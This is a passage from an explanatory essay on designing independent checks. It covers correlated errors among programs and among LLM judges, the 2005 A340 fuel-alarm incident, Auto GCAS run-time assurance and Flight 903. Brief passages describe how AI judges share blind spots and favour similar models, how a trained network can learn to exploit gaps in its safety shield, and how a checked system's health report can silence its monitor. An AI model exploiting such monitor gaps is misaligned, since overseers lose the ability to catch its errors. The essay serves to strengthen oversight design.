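The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their failures were still far from independent. The ratio of 429 joint failures to the 115 expected by chance understates the problem, because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three quarters of the 115. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than 3 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, but there were 419. The Python programs also failed together on 419 tests, as did the Rust programs.

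Most of these failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through all three is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

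Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that drop is due to the one very bad program, since the other 47 average about 173 failures. Voting is good at removing the errors of one bad program, but it can't remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs share it, because they outvote the one that is right.

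### Language models that check other models

Developers also use language models to judge the answers of other models, and a judge misses the errors that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

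Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But it is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, because a question with a plausible wrong answer is hard for both.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often, by roughly 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

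*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

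A better model and its checker can fail together less often even if the checker repeats a larger share of the model's errors, because the model makes fewer of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions and its checker repeats 40% of those errors. Both are then wrong on 8% of questions. If a better model is wrong on only 5% and its checker repeats 60% of the errors, both are wrong on 3%. But the checker can now catch at most 40% of the errors, down from 60%. Developers who assume that a check catches a larger share of errors as models improve could therefore be badly wrong.

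Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Between two models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

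9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

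People often disagree about sentences like these, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. But the panel did no better on a task with fixed right answers, where it was worth 2.0 votes. Kohli also found that choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

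Some evidence favours panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, estimates that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so in that study a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. A panel is also useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires an answer key.

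Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after a correction for accuracy.

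*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from other models in their own family, using 9,312 judgments in which no model judged its own answers. Qwen judges might prefer Qwen answers simply because those answers are better, so the study compared the support each family's answers received from judges inside and outside that family. Answers from all four families got more support from judges in the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

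The order of the answers affected even more of the verdicts. When the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time.

### What makes errors less alike

A new author comes from the same population as the others, so the inputs that were hard for them mostly remain hard. This fits the experiments, in which many joint failures remained despite a change of university, company or programming language. To reduce the covariance, a check must have difficulty with different inputs than the system it checks. The most promising ways to achieve this are to give the check different information and to have it perform a different kind of test.

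Engineers call this *functional diversity*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe subsystems that differ as much as possible in their inputs, technology and operating principles, such as aircraft instruments that use different physical effects to estimate speed. Bishop recommends looking for diversity at this level because several programs can all follow the same wrong specification perfectly. For example, a slipped electrode doesn't affect the drug pump's flow sensor.

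A different test can help even when it uses the same information. A second language model that reviews the circle program may well use the same wrong formula. But a simple test program could move a disc of the given radius across the plane in small steps and look for a position where it covers all three points. This program doesn't need to calculate the circle through the points, so it can't make that mistake. It would be unreliable for points that only just fit, but the original program probably fails on other inputs.

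None of these AI experiments tested this remedy, because the models in each worked from the same questions or specification. The case for it rests on the difficulty model and engineering practice.

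## The 2005 Airbus A340 fuel emergency: an alarm that deferred to the system it watched

On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine and, 12 minutes later, began to lose it in a second. The aircraft had more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but the tanks that fed those two engines were empty. It carried a separate unit to detect low fuel in those tanks. Other equipment discarded the unit's signal, so the pilots received no low-fuel warning.

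### The flight

*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) reconstructs the flight for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The aircraft, G-VATL, had eight fuel tanks. Each of its four engines drew from its own inner tank, and computers refilled the inner tanks from the others. When inner tank 1 fell below 17,200 kg, for example, the computers refilled it from the centre tank.

About three hours after takeoff, at 19:34 UTC, these transfers stopped. From then on, each engine had only the fuel in its own inner tank. The pilots could have moved the rest with manual switches, but they didn't know that they needed to. These warnings should have told them:

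| Time (UTC) | Fuel in inner tank 1 | Warning due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | No transfer from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | The same warning again |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | No transfer from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | No transfer from the outer tanks |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel in inner tank 1 |

None of the warnings appeared. The pilots opened the fuel page on their display six times between about 21:00 and 03:02, for about 12 seconds at most. Their procedures didn't require them to follow the distribution of fuel between tanks, and the total fuel looked right because nothing had leaked. The figure for a nearly empty tank should have turned from green to amber, but it stayed green without a signal from the fuel computer in charge.

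Inner tank 1 ran dry at 03:28, and engine 1 lost power about 40 seconds later. The pilots shut it down, then noticed the empty tank and suspected a leak. They had the fuel page open for about three minutes while inner tank 4 fell from about 230 kg to 88 kg, but nobody mentioned that tank. When engine 4 began to run down at 03:40, the commander immediately opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, and the engine recovered.

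An attempt to restart engine 1 failed because the aircraft was too high. The commander diverted to Amsterdam and landed at 04:10 on three engines, with almost 23 tonnes of fuel left. None of the 311 people on board was hurt.

### How the warnings failed

Two fuel computers shared the work. Each continuously tested itself and gave itself a health level from 0, the best, to 7. The healthier one took charge, and only that one could command the pumps and valves or send the warnings in the table. Barnett's most probable explanation runs as follows:

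1. Shortly after takeoff, a message told the pilots that computer 2 had a fault. They tried to reset it and failed.
2. Computer 2 was probably in charge anyway. At 19:34 it lost its connections to the pumps, the valves and the warning computers. It went on calculating which valves should open, but its commands went nowhere.
3. Computer 1 should have taken over. It had probably given itself a worse health level, so computer 2 stayed in charge.
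4. Computer 1 was still sending out fuel quantities. The warning computers therefore counted at least one fuel computer as working.
5. As inner tank 1 emptied, the separate unit, called a fuel data concentrator, would have signalled low fuel. The warning computers were programmed to disregard this signal unless both fuel computers had failed.

Some of this account is inference, because Barnett could not establish either fuel computer's health level. Each computer stored only its last eight faults, so later faults had overwritten the earliest ones. Both computers later passed every bench test. On 38 flights in a test aircraft, one or the other always moved the fuel correctly, although on one flight computer 2 had a serious output failure and computer 1 took over as it should.

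The manufacturer reproduced the third step on a test bench, so it is at least possible. With computer 1 on standby at health level 5, the test team disabled all of computer 2's outputs to the pumps and valves. Computer 2 reported the fault but stayed in control.

This was because the health scale put a computer with a failed output interface at level 4, but one whose two main processors disagreed at level 5. A computer that couldn't move a single valve could therefore rank as healthier than one that could. Many of the disagreements weren't real faults and arose only because the processors' clocks drifted apart. In the three months before the incident, fuel computer faults were recorded on 39% of the airline's flights with this type of aircraft.

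Each fuel computer also contained a third processor, which calculated the fuel quantity by a different method. If a low-fuel warning was due but didn't go out, this processor was supposed to shut off the computer's outputs and hand control to the other computer. A programming error in the installed software prevented it from doing so.

### A separate measurement with no authority

On three of the four lines of independence, the concentrator's alarm did fairly well. Its information didn't pass through the fuel computers, although they relied on the same probes in the tanks, so a bad probe could have misled both. Its design was different and much simpler: it signalled when the fuel fell to a fixed level, whereas the fuel computers calculated a weight. It also ran on separate hardware. But it had no authority of its own, because the warning computers applied this rule:

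Warn if the fuel computer in charge signals low fuel, OR if both fuel computers have failed AND the concentrator signals low fuel.

The warning computers could detect a failed fuel computer only if a fuel computer reported the failure or the failed computer's data stopped arriving. Neither signal shows whether fuel is reaching the engines. Computer 1 counted as working because it was still sending data, even though it wasn't controlling anything.

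After the incident, investigators fed the warning computers a low-fuel signal from the concentrators while both fuel computers appeared to be working. No warning appeared until they disconnected both fuel computers, which is how the designers had specified the equipment should behave.

Without the condition, the pilots would have had time to act. The concentrator's signal comes on when 704 to 840 kg of fuel remain in inner tank 1. The tank was losing about 2,000 kg an hour, so the warning would have come 21 to 25 minutes before the tank ran dry.

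Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to one mistake about how to judge the health of a fuel computer. The mistake affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computers, making this a common-cause failure even though different people designed the two systems. Airbus's British office was responsible for the fuel system and its French office for the warnings. They coordinated through specifications and meetings, and each kept the details of its own system. Barnett doesn't list this division of work as a cause, but it would have made the flaw harder to see, because someone would notice the danger only by comparing the two sets of rules.

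A condition like this can cancel most of the benefit of a good alarm. Suppose the fuel system silently stops transferring fuel once in 100,000 flight hours, and the chance that the separate alarm has a design fault is 1 in 1,000. If the alarm can always sound, the bound from the reactor case gives at most one unannounced failure in 100 million hours, ignoring shared sensors. Now suppose that in a tenth of the fuel system's failures, one fuel computer still appears to work. The alarm can't sound then, so unannounced failures happen at least once in a million hours, however reliable the alarm is. That is at least a hundred times as often as when the alarm can always sound.

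### The case for deferring

Barnett doesn't explain why the designers added the condition. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that they wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel level more accurately. This is a reasonable motive, because the weight of fuel at a fixed level varies with its temperature and density, which the fuel computers took into account. Frequent false alarms can also lead crews to dismiss warnings. On this aircraft, fuel computer faults had become so routine that crews reset the computer and thought no more about it, and the airline didn't require them to log a single fault that a reset cleared.

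But the condition probably prevented few false alarms. The fuel computers' own warning was set at 1,000 kg, above the range in which the concentrator signals. When everything works, that warning comes first and the concentrator only confirms it. If the concentrator signals low fuel and the fuel computers don't, one of them is wrong, which is when a second measurement is most valuable. The rule always settled the disagreement in favour of the fuel computers. A designer worried about false alarms could instead have shown the pilots a message that the two measurements disagreed. A false alarm would only have required the pilots to work through a fuel checklist.

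In March 2005, the investigators recommended that Airbus let the concentrator's signal always trigger the low-fuel warning, "regardless of the condition of the other fuel control systems". They also recommended that a fuel computer with a detected output failure never be in charge. Airbus changed the fuel computers' software and added wiring and new logic so that either source could trigger the warning.

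The rules for large airliners didn't require a low-fuel warning, although European rules for helicopters required an independent one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had proposed an independent warning for airliners in 1987 but withdrew the proposal in 2002, in favour of a later rule agreed with other countries. The investigators asked the FAA and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require an independent warning.

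EASA's *Large Aeroplanes protection against fuel low level and fuel exhaustion* (2011) cites this recommendation and counts 30 accidents and 35 incidents since 1970 in which large aircraft ran low on fuel, ran out, or had a problem that could have led to either. From 2008, EASA had required new designs to have a low-fuel warning that no single failure of the fuel gauges could disable. The requirement also covered abnormal transfers between tanks, which were the problem on G-VATL. Its gauges were right, so protection against gauge failure alone would not have been enough. EASA later added new standards for fuel indication to its general rules for large aircraft.

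### Monitoring where the fuel is

Even with full authority, the concentrator would not have warned the pilots until more than seven hours after the transfers stopped, because a low level in an inner tank is a late symptom of this fault. Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead.

The proposal is based on a general argument about where a monitor should get the properties it checks. A component's requirements usually describe tasks, such as "open this valve when the tank falls below 17,200 kg". Critical software generally carries out its specified tasks correctly, so a monitor that rechecks them will rarely find anything. Mistakes are more often in the requirements themselves, or in how the components work together. On G-VATL, checking the warning computers against their requirements would have found no error.

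A safety case is a better source because it covers the whole system. It has to state conditions that must stay true during the flight, whichever component is responsible for them. Littlewood and Rushby expect the safety case for this aircraft to include an acceptable distribution of fuel and minimum levels in the tanks that feed the engines.

A monitor could raise an alarm if inner tank 1 stayed below 17,000 kg for ten minutes while the centre tank still held fuel. The tank fell below 17,200 kg at 19:41 and was losing about 34 kg a minute, so it would have reached 17,000 kg at about 19:47. The alarm would have sounded at about 19:57, seven and a half hours before engine 1 lost power, and the pilots could then have moved the fuel manually without rushing.

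Choosing the right property to monitor would not have been enough. The first four warnings in the table already covered fuel that wasn't moving between tanks, but only the fuel computer in charge could issue them. A new distribution monitor would also have been silenced if it were subject to the same condition as the concentrator.

Fuel distribution is also harder to specify than a low fuel level, because the aircraft moves fuel to and from its tail to stay balanced. Littlewood and Rushby still think false alarms are unlikely. A distribution monitor would probably use the same fuel probes as the fuel computers, so a simple, separate sensor for low fuel would remain useful as a backup.

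### Could a false report of health silence the check?

Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, classes the incident as a monitor's failure of omission, or missed hazard. A test for this kind of failure is whether the checked system could stop the check from acting by wrongly reporting itself healthy. The drug pump's limiter passes because it cuts a flow of 40 whatever the AI system reports. If the manufacturer changed the limiter to act only when the AI system's confidence fell below 90%, it would fail the test, and it would not act in the case of the slipped electrode, where the AI system's confidence was 97%.

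A confidence score or an AI agent's statement that its task succeeded is an explicit report of health, but an implicit report can also hold back a check. On G-VATL, a steady supply of fuel quantities was enough to hold back the alarm. Designers therefore have to look for every signal from the checked system that can have this effect, including signals meant for other purposes.

They can then give the check a dangerous reading on a test bench while the checked system appears to work. The investigators did this with the warning computers, which gave no warning, as designed. The computers would have passed a test that only compared them with their specification. The bench test has to fail any check that gives no warning of a real danger, even if its designers intended that.

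## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: taking over only when recovery is about to become impossible

The A340's separate low-fuel alarm had a sound measurement but could not act on it. The F-16 fighter has a check that can act, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When a crash is imminent, this software takes the controls and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Auto GCAS checks a human pilot, but engineers use the same design to check software, including neural networks.

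In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a cockpit voice warning called out "altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times. The student couldn't respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

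More warnings would not have helped. Pilots who black out from high g-forces are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). At the rate of that dive, the aircraft would have lost more than 24,000 feet in those 27 seconds, but it had only about 17,000 feet in which to recover.

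### How Auto GCAS decides

While the pilot flies, the software repeats a short calculation in the background:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, height and motion from the navigation system.
2. It uses data on the aircraft's performance to predict the path of a recovery.
3. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain.
4. If the path is about to run into the terrain, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

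The designers gave the system three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system with only that requirement could keep every fighter at high altitude, where the aircraft would be useless for many missions. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, so they have to be willing to let it act. The second requirement therefore delays the takeover until the last moment. A human copilot couldn't safely wait that long, but software can because it reacts much faster.

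The F-22 fighter has a simpler version. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that it uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot, while the F-16 and F-35 versions follow the terrain. A fixed floor doesn't depend on an accurate map, but one high enough to clear a mountain also keeps the pilot out of the valley next to it.

### How many pilots it has saved

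The most recent count of pilots and aircraft saved comes from Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force and NASA. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the head of the company's Israeli division put the total at no fewer than 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's own page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same numbers. The government's count is slightly lower, at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

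The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending toward the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered without the system taking over. The Safety Center counted this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have broken through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. Any count of saves depends on judgments like this about what would have happened otherwise.

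Around 2016, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, and even the lowest current count is already higher. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A count of saves can't confirm the 98% estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

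By 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the arithmetic used for the Sizewell B tests gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 1 demand in 360. That level of reliability is very good for saving an unconscious pilot who would otherwise die, but it would be far too low for protecting a reactor.

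Shapiro describes the system as fully functional in the early 1990s, long before the Air Force adopted it. The program stopped at that time because of data about how often disoriented pilots crashed. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study behind the program's review had not accounted for flying hours. Mapes added those hours to the accident reports and found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

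### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex design*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In this design, a complex, unverified controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup when the state becomes too dangerous. On the F-16, the pilot is the unverified controller, and the roll and pull-up are the backup.

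The Simplex design is one form of run-time assurance. The standards organization ASTM covers run-time assurance in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Under this standard, a system consists of the complex function plus an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones and uses ground-collision avoidance as one of its examples.

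The main attraction is that developers no longer have to prove that the complex function meets the level of assurance the safety assessment requires. It can be a car component, or even a product whose source code is unavailable. The other parts still have to meet that level, so the burden of proof moves to a few small components, much as it did at Sizewell B.

But the backup's task is harder here than at Sizewell B, where the secondary system has one fixed action, shutting down the reactor, and can take it at any time. A pull-up works only if it starts early enough, so the Simplex design also needs a rule for when to switch to the backup.

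### When to switch

The backup takes control when the system's next step could leave the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. An aircraft in a steep dive can leave this set before it hits the ground, just as a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has left it before the crash.

NASA researchers have proved mathematically that a rule of this type works, without any assumption about what is inside the unverified controller. In Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the proof for a particular system needs three facts:

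- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor permits the unverified controller to run or the backup is able to take over.
- While the unverified controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe. Whenever the monitor calls for a switch, the backup is still able to take over.
- From any state in which the backup is able to take over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

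The middle condition does involve the unverified controller, but the designers only need a limit on what the controller can do between two checks, such as a maximum speed. They don't need to know why it acts as it does.

There are two ways for a monitor to check whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can calculate the full set of recoverable states in advance, which makes the check quick, but for complicated systems this calculation often becomes impractical or yields a set much smaller than the true one. The monitor can also simulate the backup from the current state, as Auto GCAS does. The simulated path must stay within all safety limits and end somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely. A car can end at a standstill, but an airplane can't stop in the air, so it might end by circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these simulations are more sensitive to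 noise the further ahead they run.

For a simple pull-up, the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, and the backup can accelerate it upward at 40 m/s². (A 5-g pull-up provides about this much, since one g only cancels gravity and the other four come to 39 m/s².) The height it loses before it stops descending is:

v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m

The backup doesn't take effect immediately, because the computer has to finish its calculation and the aircraft may have to roll upright first. If this takes half a second, the aircraft loses another 100 × 0.5 = 50 m. The switch therefore has to act at a height of at least 175 m plus a margin for errors.

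The height needed for the pull-up grows with the square of the descent speed. At 200 m/s, the pull-up takes 500 m and the delay another 100 m, so the switch has to act above 600 m. A fixed minimum height chosen for the slower descent would be too low to prevent a crash at this speed.

The time between checks also counts as delay. In one of the NASA examples, two drones fly toward each other down the same street, and the backup makes one of them swerve. Suppose they have to stay 50 m apart, each flies at up to 20 m/s, and the swerving drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². It needs √(2 × 50 / 4) = 5 seconds to move 50 m sideways. In that time the drones close by up to 200 m, so the swerve has to begin when they are at least 250 m apart. If the monitor checks only every half second, they can close by another 20 m between checks, so the monitor has to trigger the swerve at 270 m.

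### What a margin costs

In the pull-up example, the switch has to act above 175 m, but the aircraft's estimate of its height above the ground is never exact. A larger margin protects against errors in this estimate but also interrupts more pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

Suppose the height error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m. Pilots who dive at 100 m/s on purpose begin their own pull-up at 300 m on average, with a standard deviation of 30 m. The results for different margins are:

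| Margin | Takeover height | Unconscious pilots not saved | Normal dives interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 175 m | 50% | 0.03% |
| 40 m | 215 m | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 60 m | 235 m | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| 80 m | 255 m | 0.003% | 10.6% |

The first 40 m of added margin are clearly worth it. The value of the last 20 m depends on how often pilots black out. If they black out on 1 dive in 10,000, raising the margin from 60 to 80 m causes more than half a million needless interventions for each additional crash it prevents. Pilots would probably switch the system off long before it had intervened that often, which would cause far more deaths than the extra margin prevents.

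Measuring height more accurately reduces both missed unconscious pilots and interrupted normal dives. With a height error of 10 m instead of 20 m, a 40 m margin misses only 0.003% of these pilots, the same share as an 80 m margin did before, and interrupts fewer than 1% of normal dives.

The US Navy put a lot of effort into testing whether a similar system for its older F/A-18 fighters would intervene needlessly. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that two squadrons made 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 over flat desert and mountains to check for false warnings and needless takeovers. The squadrons found only minor problems, none of which required a design change, and the Navy planned to begin installing the system in 2026.

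The F/A-18 system first gives visible and audible warnings, and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. It can't move the throttles, which are manual on these aircraft. A backup with fewer controls can rescue the aircraft from fewer states, so it sometimes has to take over earlier. The Navy has acknowledged that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

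### Neural networks as the unverified controller

Because the proof treats the unverified controller as a black box, a neural network can replace the pilot. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. They followed an earlier version of the ASTM standard and used several kinds of monitor. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective. The current standard has one appendix on an autopilot that uses machine learning and another on a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls.

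If the network also computes the aircraft's position, the monitor needs a separate source for it, just as the drug pump's limiter needs its own flow sensor.

Some developers also run the safety mechanism, which researchers then call a *shield*, while they train a network by trial and error. This prevents accidents during training, but it can also teach the network to exploit gaps in the shield. Developers should therefore test how the network behaves near the limits of the recoverable set and not rely on its average record.

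The design's flight record, including about a dozen saves, comes from aircraft flown by human pilots. It is good evidence that the monitor, switch and backup work, but weaker evidence about how often a neural network would trigger them, or whether it would reach states that human pilots never reach.

### Switching or filtering

A switch replaces the unverified controller completely. The alternative is *command filtering*, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. The two can behave quite differently even when they protect against the same danger.

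Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. A switch does nothing until the car is 25 m from the wall, then brakes fully. A filter instead tracks the spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. One common type of filter limits the rate at which the spare distance shrinks to a set fraction of its current value per second, here 100%.

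At 40 m from the wall, the spare distance is 15 m, so it may shrink by at most 15 m per second. Without braking it would shrink by 20. Each m/s² of braking shortens the stopping distance by 2.5 m per second, so the filter requires braking at 2 m/s². If the driver hasn't slowed down at all by each of these points, the two designs respond as follows:

| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Switch brakes at | Filter requires at least |
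| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s² when the filter requires 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. In practice the car would slow down along the way and never need the emergency stop.

The filter is gentler on passengers and machinery than a switch. A switch can also flip back and forth near the limit, as the backup moves the system just inside the recoverable set and the unverified controller takes it out again. Designers prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the system is well clear of danger. Auto GCAS, for example, flies the aircraft to a safe path before returning control.

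But the filter also intervenes earlier, at 45 m in this example, when the driver may have been planning to brake at 30 m. For a fighter pilot on a low pass, a system that constantly adjusts the controls could be worse than one that does nothing until the last moment. Filtering also requires calculating how each possible command changes the danger, whereas switching only requires predicting what the one backup will do. Switching is therefore a good choice when needless interventions are disruptive and a reliable backup exists. Filtering is better for a system that often operates near its limits, such as a robot arm working next to people.

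### What the design needs

The success of Auto GCAS depends on four conditions, and an AI agent that works on the open internet meets few of them:

| Condition | F-16 near the ground | AI agent on the open internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known model of what happens next | The laws of flight and measured aircraft performance | No equation predicts how people and other software will respond to a message or command |
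| A short list of dangers | Hitting the ground | Fraud, data loss, leaked secrets and many others that nobody has listed |
| A backup that works | Roll upright and pull up | Stopping often works, but can leave a task half done |
| Trustworthy sensors | Navigation system and terrain map | Often text that the agent wrote or that a stranger could have altered |

The lack of a model is probably the most serious problem, because the switching rule depends on having one. Without a prediction of what happens next, a monitor can't distinguish a recoverable state from an unrecoverable one. It can only check whether something has already gone wrong, which may be too late, or forbid whole categories of actions, which causes many needless interventions. A self-driving car is an intermediate case, since engineers know very well how a car brakes but much less about what a pedestrian will do.

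Developers can create some of these conditions. If an agent edits a separate copy of a company's database, the consequences stay inside the copy, and deleting it reliably undoes them. The recoverable set then includes almost anything the agent might do to the copy, so the check is needed at the step that transfers the changes to the real database. This doesn't work for a payment or an email to a customer, which no backup controller can undo once it has taken effect.

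## American Airlines Flight 903: a rule that treated a real stall as bad data

Auto GCAS waits until a crash is imminent, so it rarely takes over needlessly. By contrast, a check on American Airlines Flight 903 intervened needlessly on 12 May 1997, while the pilots were recovering from a stall. A rule in the computers behind their main instruments treated the aircraft's violent motion as a sign of bad data, so the computers reset themselves and the screens went blank.

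### The flight

The Airbus A300 was flying from Boston to Miami with 165 people on board. NTSB Reports (1997), a website that copies US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, reproduces the investigators' final account. The aircraft levelled off at 16,000 feet and began a right turn to hold until it could land. Its speed had dropped below 180 knots, and its bank increased past 50 degrees. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of their lift. For about 34 seconds it pitched, yawed and rolled, until the pilots regained control at about 13,000 feet. One passenger suffered a serious injury and a flight attendant a minor one.

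The pilots normally read their speed, altitude and attitude (the angle of the wings and nose to the horizon) from electronic displays. They probably couldn't see the horizon, because the aircraft had just entered cloud. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the captain reported that the displays disappeared for "2 to 3 seconds" and a white diagonal slash replaced them. The first officer said the displays disappeared "when the situation was at its gravest". Without them, the pilots had only the standby instruments. An aircraft that keeps rolling at 40 degrees a second turns through 80 to 120 degrees in 2 to 3 seconds.

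Airbus told the NTSB what the slash meant. The computers that draw the displays also tracked how fast the roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed were changing. If one of these changed too fast, the computer reset and spent several seconds testing itself, to find out whether the data was unreliable. The limit for roll was 40 degrees a second, and the flight recorder shows that Flight 903 really did roll faster than that. (Littlewood and Rushby describe the reset as that of an avionics bus, a data line between instruments, but the NTSB's account places it in the display computers.)

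The reset didn't cause the stall. The NTSB blamed the pilots for letting the speed drop and for their recovery technique, and its finding of probable cause doesn't mention the displays. The pilots also recovered despite the reset. The case is therefore evidence of a dangerous design, but it can't show how often such a reset would lead to a crash.

### Three questions about a check

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor on Flight 903 did not fail. It had a rule about roll rates, and it applied the rule correctly. To find what was wrong with it, assessors have to ask three separate questions:

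1. Does the check implement its rule correctly?
2. Does the rule's monitored property track the real danger?
3. Is the response safe if the rule is wrong?

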